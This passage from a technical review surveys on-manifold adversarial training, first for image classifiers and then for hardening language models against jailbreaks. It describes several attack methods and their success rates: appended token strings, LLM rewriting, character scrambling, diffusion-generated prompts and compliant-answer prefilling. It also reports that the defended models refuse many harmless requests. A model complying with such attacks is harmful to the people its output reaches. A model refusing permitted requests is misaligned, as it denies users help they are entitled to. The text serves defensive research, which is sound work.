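The largest reported gain is 30 percentage points, on parts of ImageNet-C, a version of ImageNet with added corruptions such as snow and frost. A model of variation fitted on one dataset also improved robustness on others, so it can be fitted once and reused for several classifiers.

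Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning*, learn the change from pairs of images, such as the same scene in two kinds of light. They define the set of permitted images as

$$S(x) = \{\, g(z, x) : \|z\|_2 \le \epsilon \,\}$$

Here g is the decoder of a conditional VAE, and it takes both the original image and a latent code z. The limit ε applies to z, not to pixel changes. During VAE training, an encoder takes both images of a pair and produces a code, which the decoder must use to turn the original into the altered image. Wong and Kolter say that their images avoid the usual blur of VAEs because the decoder already has the original.

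They check whether the set contains a close match for altered images that the model has not seen, and whether images decoded from random codes are also close. For corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the average error was 0.005 for the best match and 0.029 for random codes. They prove that a low enough training loss ensures both properties, but acknowledge that real VAEs may not reach the limits in the proof.

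They then trained CIFAR-10 classifiers against 12 corruptions, including kinds of blur and weather, and used three others only for testing. The last two columns give accuracy when PGD searches the latent code for the worst corruption within each of two budgets.

| Training method | Clean | 12 known corruptions | 3 new corruptions | Worst case, ε = 3.9 | Worst case, ε = 10.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
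| Normal | 95.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Adversarial, L∞ pixel limit | 89.7% | 71.2% | 80.3% | 50.7% | 23.6% |
| Corrupted images, no learned model | 90.6% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 37.2% | 17.8% |
| Random samples from the learned model | 94.5% | 90.5% | 89.6% | 63.3% | 43.4% |
| Worst-case search in the learned model | 94.6% | 90.3% | 89.9% | 66.1% | 55.6% |

(In their text, Wong and Kolter compare 66% with 17.8% for training on corrupted images at the smaller budget. The table gives 37.2% there, and 17.8% at the larger budget.)

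The learned model brought accuracy on corrupted images close to that on clean ones and lowered clean accuracy by less than one point. Using adversarial search instead of random samples changed accuracy on clean, corrupted and newly corrupted images by at most 0.3 points. The search helped only against a worst-case attack that used the same VAE as the training, so this result may partly reflect that VAE's flaws.

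Random samples therefore seem good enough if the concern is ordinary fog and blur, and they take far less computation. If the learned model needs three times as much computation as the classifier, as in the earlier illustration, an update with one random sample takes about 2.5 units instead of 21.

The lighting experiment was less favourable to the learned model, which was a poor substitute for real photographs under ordinary lighting changes. Wong and Kolter used about a thousand scenes, each photographed in 25 kinds of light, and trained networks to label the material at every point. Under ordinary lighting changes, training directly on the photographs gave 45.2% accuracy, compared with 41.7% for adversarial search in the learned model. The search did better only in the worst case, with 35.4% against 27.1% at the largest budget.

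The need for pairs is another limitation. A program can corrupt any number of CIFAR-10 images, but photographing a thousand scenes in 25 kinds of light takes a lot of work. The main experiments also don't test the classifiers trained with the learned model against norm-bounded attacks. These classifiers probably have little protection against such attacks, because their training never included arbitrary pixel changes.

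### Blending training images

Interpolation needs neither a generator nor a list of transformations. The basic method, mixup, blends two training images and blends their labels in the same proportion. An image that is 90% cat and 10% dog gets the label "90% cat, 10% dog". Tran, Ngole Mboula and Starck (2020), in *Manifold Attack*, let an attack choose the proportion γ:

$$\min_{w} \sum_{i,j} \max_{0\le\gamma\le 1} \mathcal{L}\big(f(\gamma x_i + (1-\gamma)x_j;\, w),\ \gamma y_i + (1-\gamma)y_j\big)$$

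The search has only one variable per pair. It starts from a random proportion and takes a single gradient step, so each update needs about twice as much computation as in ordinary training.

An even blend of two photographs looks like a double exposure and is unlikely to lie on the data manifold, so the method mostly uses blends dominated by one image. Tran and colleagues draw the starting value of the blending proportion, γ, from a distribution that gives about 58% of blends at least 95% of one image. Small gradient steps then keep γ near that value.

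The method was tested with a ResNet-50 on 948 ImageNet classes, with 400 training images per class. The attacked images were made by running FGSM, a one-step attack, against a different network. CutMix pastes a patch of one image into another.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on transferred FGSM images |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 66.16% | 18.31% |
| Mixup | 67.87% | 24.43% |
| Adversarial mixup, small steps | 68.18% | 29.18% |
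| Adversarial mixup, large steps | 67.43% | 36.38% |
| CutMix | 69.06% | 18.76% |

Most of the gain in clean accuracy comes from blending. Adding the adversarial search with small steps to mixup raised clean accuracy by 0.31 points, about one standard error for a test set of 47,400 images. CutMix had the highest clean accuracy without any search.

Adversarial mixup's twelve-point gain over mixup on the attacked images is large, but the attack was weak. It took one step and had no access to the network under test. Stutz and colleagues found that attacks transferred from another network could succeed 10% of the time or less where direct attacks succeeded at least 80% of the time. Lin and colleagues' on-manifold classifier had also appeared more robust under FGSM than it was. The results therefore don't show whether adversarial mixup would withstand PGD or AutoAttack.

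The evidence that the search helps is better when labels are scarce. Tran and colleagues added the search to MixMatch, a method that applies mixup to labelled and unlabelled images together. With 250 labels, the average test error fell from 12.65% to 10.57% on CIFAR-10 and from 7.0% to 5.47% on SVHN. The error fell in all four random splits of each dataset.

Manifold Mixup blends hidden-layer activations instead of pixels. Interpolated adversarial training blends adversarially perturbed images as well as clean ones. Only interpolated adversarial training includes a norm-bounded attack, so by the geometric argument it is more likely to preserve pixel robustness.

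### Steering the pixel attack with features

The earlier layers of a classifier compute a list of numbers, called features, which the last layer uses to make its decision. In *Manifold-Constrained Adversarial Training for Long-Tailed Robustness via Geometric Alignment*, Xian, Yang and Yu (2026) model each class in this feature space. Their method, MCAT, is meant for long-tailed data, in which a few classes have many images and the rest have few.

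For each class y, a small network G_y turns a latent code into a list of features. The distance from the features u of an image to the class is

$$d_y(u) = \min_{z}\ \|u - G_y(z)\|_2^2$$

The attack still changes pixels within the usual limit ε, but it now has to balance a higher loss against this distance. Each step is

$$\delta_{k+1} = \Pi_{\epsilon}\Big(\delta_k + a\,\nabla_x\big[\mathcal{L}(f(x+\delta_k),\,y) - \lambda\, d_y(\phi(x+\delta_k))\big]\Big)$$

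φ(x) stands for the features of x, a is the step size, λ sets the weight of the distance, and Π_ε returns the perturbation to the permitted range. With λ = 0.1, the value Xian and colleagues use, a perturbation with a loss of 2.0 and a squared distance of 12 scores 2.0 − 1.2 = 0.8. One with a loss of 1.5 and a squared distance of 4 scores 1.5 − 0.4 = 1.1, so it ranks higher in the attack despite its lower loss.

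MCAT also adds a term that spaces the classes' weight vectors in the last layer at equal angles. Without this term, the common classes can push the rare classes' vectors close together.

Each class has its own generator with about 1.7 million weights, so the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 need 170 million, roughly 15 times as many as the ResNet-18 that the generators help to train. Each image uses only the generator of its own class, which keeps the computation low. Training took 18% longer with five steps to find the nearest code than with none. Xian and colleagues don't give the time for standard adversarial training.

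MCAT was tested on datasets whose largest class has 100 times as many training images as the smallest. The table reports accuracy averaged over classes, so rare classes count as much as common ones. Self-distillation was the strongest earlier method in the comparison.

| Dataset | Training method | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Robust accuracy, rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
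| CIFAR-100 | Standard adversarial | 39.8% | 15.6% | 11.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Self-distillation | 47.2% | 23.1% | 16.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | MCAT | 51.8% | 27.4% | 20.0% |
| TinyImageNet | Standard adversarial | 31.2% | 11.4% | 8.1% |
| TinyImageNet | Self-distillation | 37.9% | 18.2% | 13.4% |
| TinyImageNet | MCAT | 42.3% | 22.6% | 16.8% |

MCAT has the best result in every column, by a margin much larger than the variation between its three runs. Pixel robustness can persist here because the attack can still change any pixel.

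It is less clear how much the manifold penalty contributes. On CIFAR-100, the penalty alone raised class-averaged robust accuracy by 2.1 points and accuracy on rare classes under attack by 3.7. The penalty alone added 0.2 points to overall clean accuracy and the angle term alone added 0.4, but the two together added 6.2. Xian and colleagues don't explain this jump. They list the modified attack only for the full method, so the penalty-only version may have used ordinary PGD.

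MCAT's overall robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 also varies between the paper's tables for what seems to be the same setting. It is 34.6% in the main results, 31.5% in a comparison of imbalance levels and 37.5% in a test of the latent search. MCAT leads self-distillation by about 3 points in both tables that compare them, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact values.

### Does closeness in feature space mean closeness to real data?

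Keeping an image's learned features nearly constant doesn't necessarily keep the image on the data manifold. A ResNet-18 reduces the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image to 512 features, so around any image there are at least 2,560 independent directions in which a tiny step leaves the features almost unchanged. Many of these directions probably lead off the manifold.

The two kinds of closeness can differ greatly, as in the two-input classifier from earlier. Its only feature is the score x₁ + 4x₂. The real point (1, 0) has a score of 1, and so does (−3, 1), which lies off the manifold and closer to the other class. A penalty on the feature would be the same for both points, even though one is less realistic.

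The penalty can also be high for a real image. Suppose the classifier misreads an odd but genuine handwritten 5 as a 6. The image's features then lie on the 6s' side of the boundary, usually far from those of typical 5s, so the penalty is high. MCAT may therefore steer the attack away from the images that on-manifold training is meant to find.

Xian and colleagues report that MCAT's adversarial examples stay closer to their classes, but they measure this with the same feature distance that training penalizes. An independent test would use data with a known manifold, such as FONTS, and measure how far the attacked images are from that manifold.

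The generators themselves raise another doubt. According to the paper, they learn by minimizing

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,z}\ \|G_y(z) - \phi(x)\|_2^2$$

with the code z drawn independently of the image x. The best solution is then to ignore z and always return the average features of the class, which reduces the "manifold" to a single point. But the search for the nearest code did affect the results. Without it, robust accuracy was 32.4% instead of 37.5%, so the actual training probably differed from this formula. The rarest classes are also tiny. If the largest CIFAR-100 class keeps its 500 images, the smallest has five, which is very little for fitting 1.7 million weights.

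The theory doesn't settle the question either. Xian and colleagues claim that MCAT's training loss bounds the ordinary robust loss, up to an error that shrinks as λ grows. But their proof adds the distance term that the method subtracts. With the sign corrected, the same argument gives an error that grows with λ.

MCAT may work simply because its penalty weakens the attack, and weaker attacks may suit classes with few images. Comparing MCAT with ordinary PGD at a smaller ε would test this.

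### How the four substitutes compare

The last column uses the same illustrative units as before (6 for standard adversarial training) and leaves out the computation needed to fit a learned model or the feature generators.

| Substitute | Clean accuracy | Norm-bounded robustness | Natural changes not seen in training | Units per update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known transformations | Higher on EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST | No clear gain | Not tested | About 6 |
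| Learned transformations | 0.6 points lower on CIFAR-10 | Not in the main tests | 89.9%, against 68.1% for normal training | 21, or 2.5 with random samples |
| Interpolation (adversarial mixup) | Up to 2 points higher on part of ImageNet | Tested only with a weak transferred attack | Not tested | About 2 |
| Feature-space penalty, without the angle term | 1.5 points higher on long-tailed CIFAR-100 | 2.1 points higher under AutoAttack | Not tested | About 7 |

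## Does the idea carry over to language models?

The idea partly carries over to language models. Training on generated prompts that read like real text protects a model against similar prompts, while other adversarial training does not. But the best results are on test prompts made by the same kind of generator as the training prompts. When other researchers attacked the trained models with prompts from a different source, the attack succeeded on more than a third of harmful requests.

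### What changes with text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama 3 8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens and turns each one into an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers. A prompt of 20 tokens becomes 81,920 numbers, but only combinations of the 128,000 fixed embeddings correspond to text. Text is therefore a set of isolated points, with no tangent directions and no way to move between points in small steps without leaving the set. For language models, "manifold" is a loose name for the prompts that someone might plausibly write.

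A limit on the size of a change also works badly for text. Deleting the word "not" is a tiny edit that reverses a sentence's meaning, while translating a request changes every word but keeps its meaning. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) points out that adversarially trained models still fail when someone puts a harmful request in the past tense or in another language.

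The goal changes too, because a response has no single correct label. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, write it as

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\max_{\tilde x\in\mathcal{A}(x)}\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta(\cdot\mid\tilde x)}\big[h(x,y)\big]\Big]$$

Here θ are the model's weights, x is a harmful request, and 𝒜(x) is the set of prompts that an attacker can make from x without changing its intent. The model samples a response y, and h is 1 if the response helps with the request and 0 otherwise. In tests, a second model judges the responses. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which at least one attempt produces a harmful response.

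### Perturbing embeddings instead of words

Finding the worst prompt in 𝒜(x) is slow because an attacker has to try many wordings on the model. Continuous adversarial training changes the embeddings instead, so it can follow the gradient as PGD does with pixels. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues, 2024) describes this as orders of magnitude more efficient than searching over text.

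Latent adversarial training applies the same idea to the activations inside the network. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) gives the objective as

$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\|\delta\|_2 < 6}\ \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,y\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\big)$$

where f computes the activations up to some layer and g computes the output from them. The attack looks for a perturbation δ that makes the harmless response y unlikely and the harmful response ỹ likely, and training then reverses this. In that implementation, the attack takes 16 gradient steps and acts on the embeddings and three deeper layers. According to *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits* (2026), deeper activations represent concepts more abstractly, so training there can change a model more persistently than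 training on altered inputs.

(The word "latent" is misleading here. These activations belong to the model under attack, whereas the latent codes in on-manifold training belong to a generative model.)

A perturbed embedding almost never matches any token, so both methods train on inputs that no text can produce, which makes them the counterpart of standard adversarial training. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) offers some theory for why they still help against real text attacks. It proves a bound on the error under such attacks for a simplified type of transformer, and the bound shrinks as the embedding perturbations used in training grow.

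Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), however, argue in *MixAT* that continuous perturbations miss some of the weaknesses that text attacks exploit, and they add text attacks to the training. A translated request may also be too far from the original in embedding space for a local search to find anything like it.

### Earlier manifold methods for text

Researchers had used text manifolds before, without searching along them for worst cases. *SSMBA* (2020) corrupts a training text to move it off the manifold, then reconstructs it to bring it back at a slightly different place. For example, a few words can be hidden and a language model can fill them in. Adding the new texts to the training data improved accuracy on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of text in experiments with nine datasets and four types of model.

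*Textual Manifold-based Defense Against Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2022) is closer to Defense-GAN. According to *Masked Language Model Based Textual Adversarial Example Detection* (2023), the method fits a GAN to continuous representations of normal text and projects each input onto the GAN's manifold before classifying it.

### Distributional Adversarial Training

Hu and colleagues published Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT) in February 2026. DAT needs prompts that people might write and that lead to harmful responses. An ordinary language model writes from left to right, so it can't easily work backwards from a harmful response to a prompt that would produce it.

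A diffusion language model can. It learns to restore text in which some tokens are hidden, wherever they are. DAT gives such a model a harmful response y with the prompt hidden, and the model fills in the prompt over many steps. The result is approximately a sample from

$$q(x\mid y) = \frac{q(x)\,q(y\mid x)}{q(y)}$$

where q is the distribution of natural text. A prompt is likely under this distribution if it is common in itself and if the response often follows it. Suppose prompt A is 100 times as common as prompt B, but y follows A once in 10,000 cases and B once in 50. Their weights are then 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01 and 1 × 0.02 = 0.02, so the generator should produce B twice as often as A.

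DAT then perturbs the embeddings of the generated prompts during training:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{y}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{diff}}(\cdot\mid y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\mathcal{L}\big(p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The loss 𝓛 is high when the harmful response y is likely. In practice, training makes y less likely and a refusal more likely. Half of the training data is ordinary requests, meant to keep the model useful. The attack takes 20 gradient steps for Llama and 40 for Qwen. It probably never reaches its size limit of 10 million, so the number and size of the steps restrict it instead.

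Because the diffusion model never runs inside the training loop, DAT is closer to adding generated images to standard adversarial training than to searching through a generator's latent codes.

### What the bound guarantees

DAT minimizes the average loss over generated prompts, although its purpose is to lower the loss on natural ones. Hu and colleagues prove that the two averages satisfy

$$\big|\mathcal{R}_{\text{natural}}(\theta)-\mathcal{R}_{\text{generated}}(\theta)\big| \le 2M\varepsilon$$

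The proof assumes that the loss after the worst perturbation always lies between −M and M, which clipping can ensure. It also assumes that the total variation distance between the distributions of natural and generated prompts for a response, averaged over harmful responses, is at most ε. The bound follows because turning one distribution into the other requires moving at most a share ε of the probability on average, and each move changes the loss by at most 2M.

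With M = 5 and ε = 0.1, the averages differ by at most 1. But ε is unknown, and for long texts it is probably close to 1. Suppose a generator writes 64-token prompts and, at each position, puts 5% of its probability on tokens that no real prompt would have there. Only 0.95⁶⁴, or about 4%, of its prompts contain no such token. The distance is then at least 0.96 and the bound at least 1.92M. That bound is barely informative, because the loss lies between −M and M and so the averages can never differ by more than 2M.

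An average is also the wrong measure when an attacker can choose the prompt. If one natural prompt in 1,000 produces a harmful response, the average failure rate is 0.1%, but an attacker who tries 1,024 random prompts succeeds 64% of the time. The bound also doesn't account for how DAT selects its training prompts. DAT generates 1,000 prompts per behaviour (a type of harmful request) and trains on the 16 that make the harmful response most likely under the model it is defending, so the training prompts don't follow the generator's distribution.

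### Results on two models

Hu and colleagues tested Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B with five attacks. The first searches for a string of tokens to append to the request. In the second, another language model keeps rewriting the request. The third randomly scrambles letters within the request's words, switches capitals and alters single characters. The fourth, "inpainting", uses 1,024 prompts from a diffusion language model. The fifth repeats the original request 1,000 times. It succeeded on at most 2% of requests against DAT, and the table includes it only in the column for any attack.

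The last column gives the share of XSTest's 250 safe prompts that the model answers. These prompts resemble harmful ones; for example, a user may ask how to "kill" a computer process.

| Model | Training | Appended string | Rewriting | Random changes | Inpainting | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | No adversarial training | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
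| Llama3-8B | Continuous | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| Llama3-8B | Latent | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Llama3-8B | MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Llama3-8B | Generated prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| Llama3-8B | DAT | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | No adversarial training | 92% | 45% | 98% | 99% | 100% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Continuous | 9% | 14% | 11% | 92% | 93% | 54.4% |
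| Qwen2.5-14B | MixAT | 5% | 2% | 0% | 75% | 75% | 38.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DAT | 5% | 0% | 2% | 14% | 18% | 46.4% |

At least one attack succeeded against DAT on 36% of requests for Llama and 18% for Qwen, compared with 77% and 75% for MixAT, the next-best defence.

Continuous training stopped the random changes completely but hardly reduced the success of inpainting. Training on generated prompts without embedding perturbations had nearly the opposite effect. Either method alone left 88% of requests vulnerable to at least one attack. Only the combination defended against both types of attack, as with latent and pixel perturbations of images.

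More generated prompts also helped. As Hu and colleagues increased the number per behaviour from 1 to 16, the success rate of inpainting on Llama fell from 54% to 22%. The models in this comparison all answered about 40% of harmless requests, so the fall is unlikely to come from refusing more requests overall. The main table gives 32% for what should be the same number of prompts, probably because the model there answered more harmless requests (46.4%), and models that refuse less often are easier to attack. For the same reason, the 22% shouldn't be compared with MixAT's 77%.

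The choice of prompts mattered more than their number. After training on the 16 least effective of the 1,000 generated prompts, inpainting still succeeded on 61% of requests, a worse result than training on a single effective prompt. This experiment doesn't show, as Hu and colleagues conclude, that the training prompts have to come from the "high-likelihood manifold of natural attacks". They ranked the prompts by how likely the harmful response was to follow, which measures how well a prompt works as an attack, not how natural it is. The result may only mean that models learn more from hard examples than from easy ones. Comparing natural and unnatural prompts that work equally well would separate the two explanations.

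### Does the test favour the training method?

DAT learns from prompts written by a diffusion language model, and inpainting, the attack on which it outperforms its rivals, uses prompts from the same kind of model. For continuous training on Llama, latent training and MixAT, the share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded equals inpainting's own success rate. DAT's whole advantage over MixAT comes from inpainting. The other four attacks together succeeded on between 8% and 18% of requests against DAT on Llama, and between 4% and 10% against MixAT. On Qwen, the ranges are 5–8% and 5–7%. In each range, the lower figure is the success rate of the most successful single attack, and the higher one is the sum of all four.

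This problem is common in the field. *CHASE* (2026) notes that earlier adversarial training methods for language models usually trained and tested on the same family of attacks. The latent attacks in the image studies had the same weakness.

The rewriting attack is a fairer test because its prompts also read as natural text but are written by an ordinary language model. Hu and colleagues report that it succeeded on 13% of requests both after training on generated prompts alone and after continuous training. Generated prompts therefore gave no more protection than continuous training against natural prompts from another source, although a difference would be hard to see when the success rate is this low.

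Akhondzadeh and colleagues have since attacked the released DAT models with their own implementation of the same attacks. They used 100 test behaviours that don't overlap with the 100 used in training. The table compares the success rates of their attacks with the original ones. Circuit breakers are a defence that disrupts the internal activations associated with harmful output.

| Model | Training | Rewriting: original | Rewriting: re-test | Inpainting: original | Inpainting: re-test | Any attack: original | Any attack: re-test |
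|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | No adversarial training | 30% | 70% | 98% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama3-8B | Latent | 15% | 56% | 94% | 92% | 94% | 96% |
| Llama3-8B | Circuit breakers | 9% | 48% | 92% | 92% | 94% | 98% |
| Llama3-8B | DAT | 8% | 38% | 32% | 15% | 36% | 47% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | No adversarial training | 45% | 92% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DAT | 0% | 35% | 14% | 11% | 18% | 44% |

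The protection against inpainting held up on new behaviours, so the models didn't just memorize the training requests. The rewriting attack did much better than before against every model, probably because the implementation was stronger rather than because of a fault in DAT. On Qwen, it raised the share of behaviours on which at least one attack succeeded from 18% to 44%, far more than chance would explain with 100 behaviours.

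DAT still did better than the other defences in the re-test, but its lead depended heavily on the source of the prompts. On Llama, the attack success rate under inpainting was 77 points lower against DAT than against latent training. Under rewriting, it was 18 points lower than against latent training and only 10 points lower than against circuit breakers, and the 10-point gap could be chance. This supports a milder form of the objection. Training on the generated prompts seems to help somewhat against natural prompts in general, and much more against those from diffusion language models. The re-test didn't include MixAT, DAT's closest rival, so it is unknown whether DAT would still beat it.

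### Covering the prompts doesn't cover the responses

Even a perfect model of natural prompts would leave part of the problem unsolved, because a language model generates each token from both the prompt and the response so far. DAT broadens the range of prompts but trains on few responses.

Akhondzadeh and colleagues examined this by giving the models the first words of a compliant answer and letting them continue. Without this opening, the DAT version of Qwen almost always refused. When given eight tokens of a compliant answer, it no longer refused directly. It complied in a small share of cases and mostly produced broken output, such as a single repeated token. Broken output does no harm, so in most cases this isn't a safety failure, but the model had not learned to switch to a refusal after a compliant opening.

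The model also gave the same refusal, word for word, in 99.66% of 100,000 responses to harmful requests. Before the training, its most common response made up 0.03%. Akhondzadeh and colleagues attribute this to the training loss, which rewards one refusal text and penalizes the next token of one harmful text. The loss does not constrain the model's predictions after a compliant opening that appears in neither text. They prove that two models can have equal loss even if one always recovers from such an opening and the other never does. The proof treats the model's predictions after different openings as independent, but a real network uses the same weights for all of them, so it may generalize.

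In adversarial self-distillation, the attacked model writes a response, and training moves its predictions at each token towards those of a frozen copy that sees the original request. At least one attack succeeded on 14% of requests for Qwen and 8% for Llama. Two rounds of this training on top of DAT reduced the figure for Qwen to 1%.

These results have the same weakness as DAT's, but to a greater degree, because the models were trained on the same types of attack used in the test, except that Qwen's training left out one type, repeating the original request. Akhondzadeh and colleagues also chose the Llama version with the lowest attack success rate on the test behaviours, and further training raised that rate to 14% and then 16%.

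### What DAT costs

DAT generates 100,000 prompts for 100 behaviours and keeps 1,600. When Akhondzadeh and colleagues rebuilt the generator's side of the method with LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter diffusion language model, they used 64 steps per prompt. At that setting, sampling the prompts takes 6.4 million forward passes, and ranking them takes another 100,000 through the model being defended.

Sampling the prompts seems to take roughly ten times as much computation as the adversarial training of Llama. If each of the six passes over the data covers all 1,600 prompts, with 20 attack steps and one update for each, training takes about 200,000 forward passes and as many backward passes. That is equivalent to about 600,000 forward passes, counting a backward pass as two. Sampling only has to happen once, and other models could use the same prompts after a new ranking. Keeping 16 prompts instead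 of one requires no extra sampling, since both come from the same 1,000 samples.

The loss of helpfulness is harder to accept. After DAT, the share of harmless requests that Llama answers fell from 66.0% to 46.4%, and Qwen's share fell from 74.8% to 46.4%. The falls were larger in the re-test, which used a different judge: from 80.0% to 42.4% for Llama and from 84.0% to 50.0% for Qwen. This loss doesn't show up in tests of knowledge. On MMLU, a broad set of multiple-choice questions, Llama scored 63.8% before DAT and 63.9% after it.

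Generated prompts are probably not the main cause, since continuous training alone lowered Llama's share to the same 46.4%, while generated prompts alone lowered it to 53.6%. The newer method, adversarial self-distillation, doesn't solve the problem either. After this training, Qwen answered only 31.2% of harmless requests, and it wrongly refused some prompts that used words such as "kill" harmlessly. All these models may be robust partly because they refuse anything that looks dangerous.

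### Cheaper sources of prompts

Several methods try to broaden the training prompts without a diffusion model. Liu, Sheng and colleagues had the same aim before DAT in *Forewarned is Forearmed* (2025). They compared the embeddings of real attacks with those of existing safety data and generated instructions over several rounds to fill the gap. They reported much lower attack success on three model families with no loss of usefulness.

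Reusing published attacks takes the least work. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) pairs 100 harmful requests with rewritten versions from public datasets and trains the model to respond to both in the same way. These datasets contain only known attacks. *CHASE* instead uses reinforcement learning to discover new attack prompts, and reports broader protection than from training on fixed templates. But the resulting model refuses more than 70% of harmless prompts involving figurative language, the privacy of fictional characters, or games and stories.

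*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) gives more weight to the hardest adversarial examples in the existing training set and generates no prompts. Reweighting can't add past-tense requests to a set that has none, so it can't fill the gap that DAT addresses.

*Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) uses no harmful prompts. It applies latent adversarial training to 66 statements about personality traits, whereas earlier latent training used 500 to 4,500 harmful examples and at least 150,000 harmless ones. The reasoning is that a model that isn't trained on any particular harm has to generalize to all of them. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) reduces the computation for the attack by running it on a pruned copy of the model. This would save little with DAT, because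 most of its computation goes into sampling the prompts.
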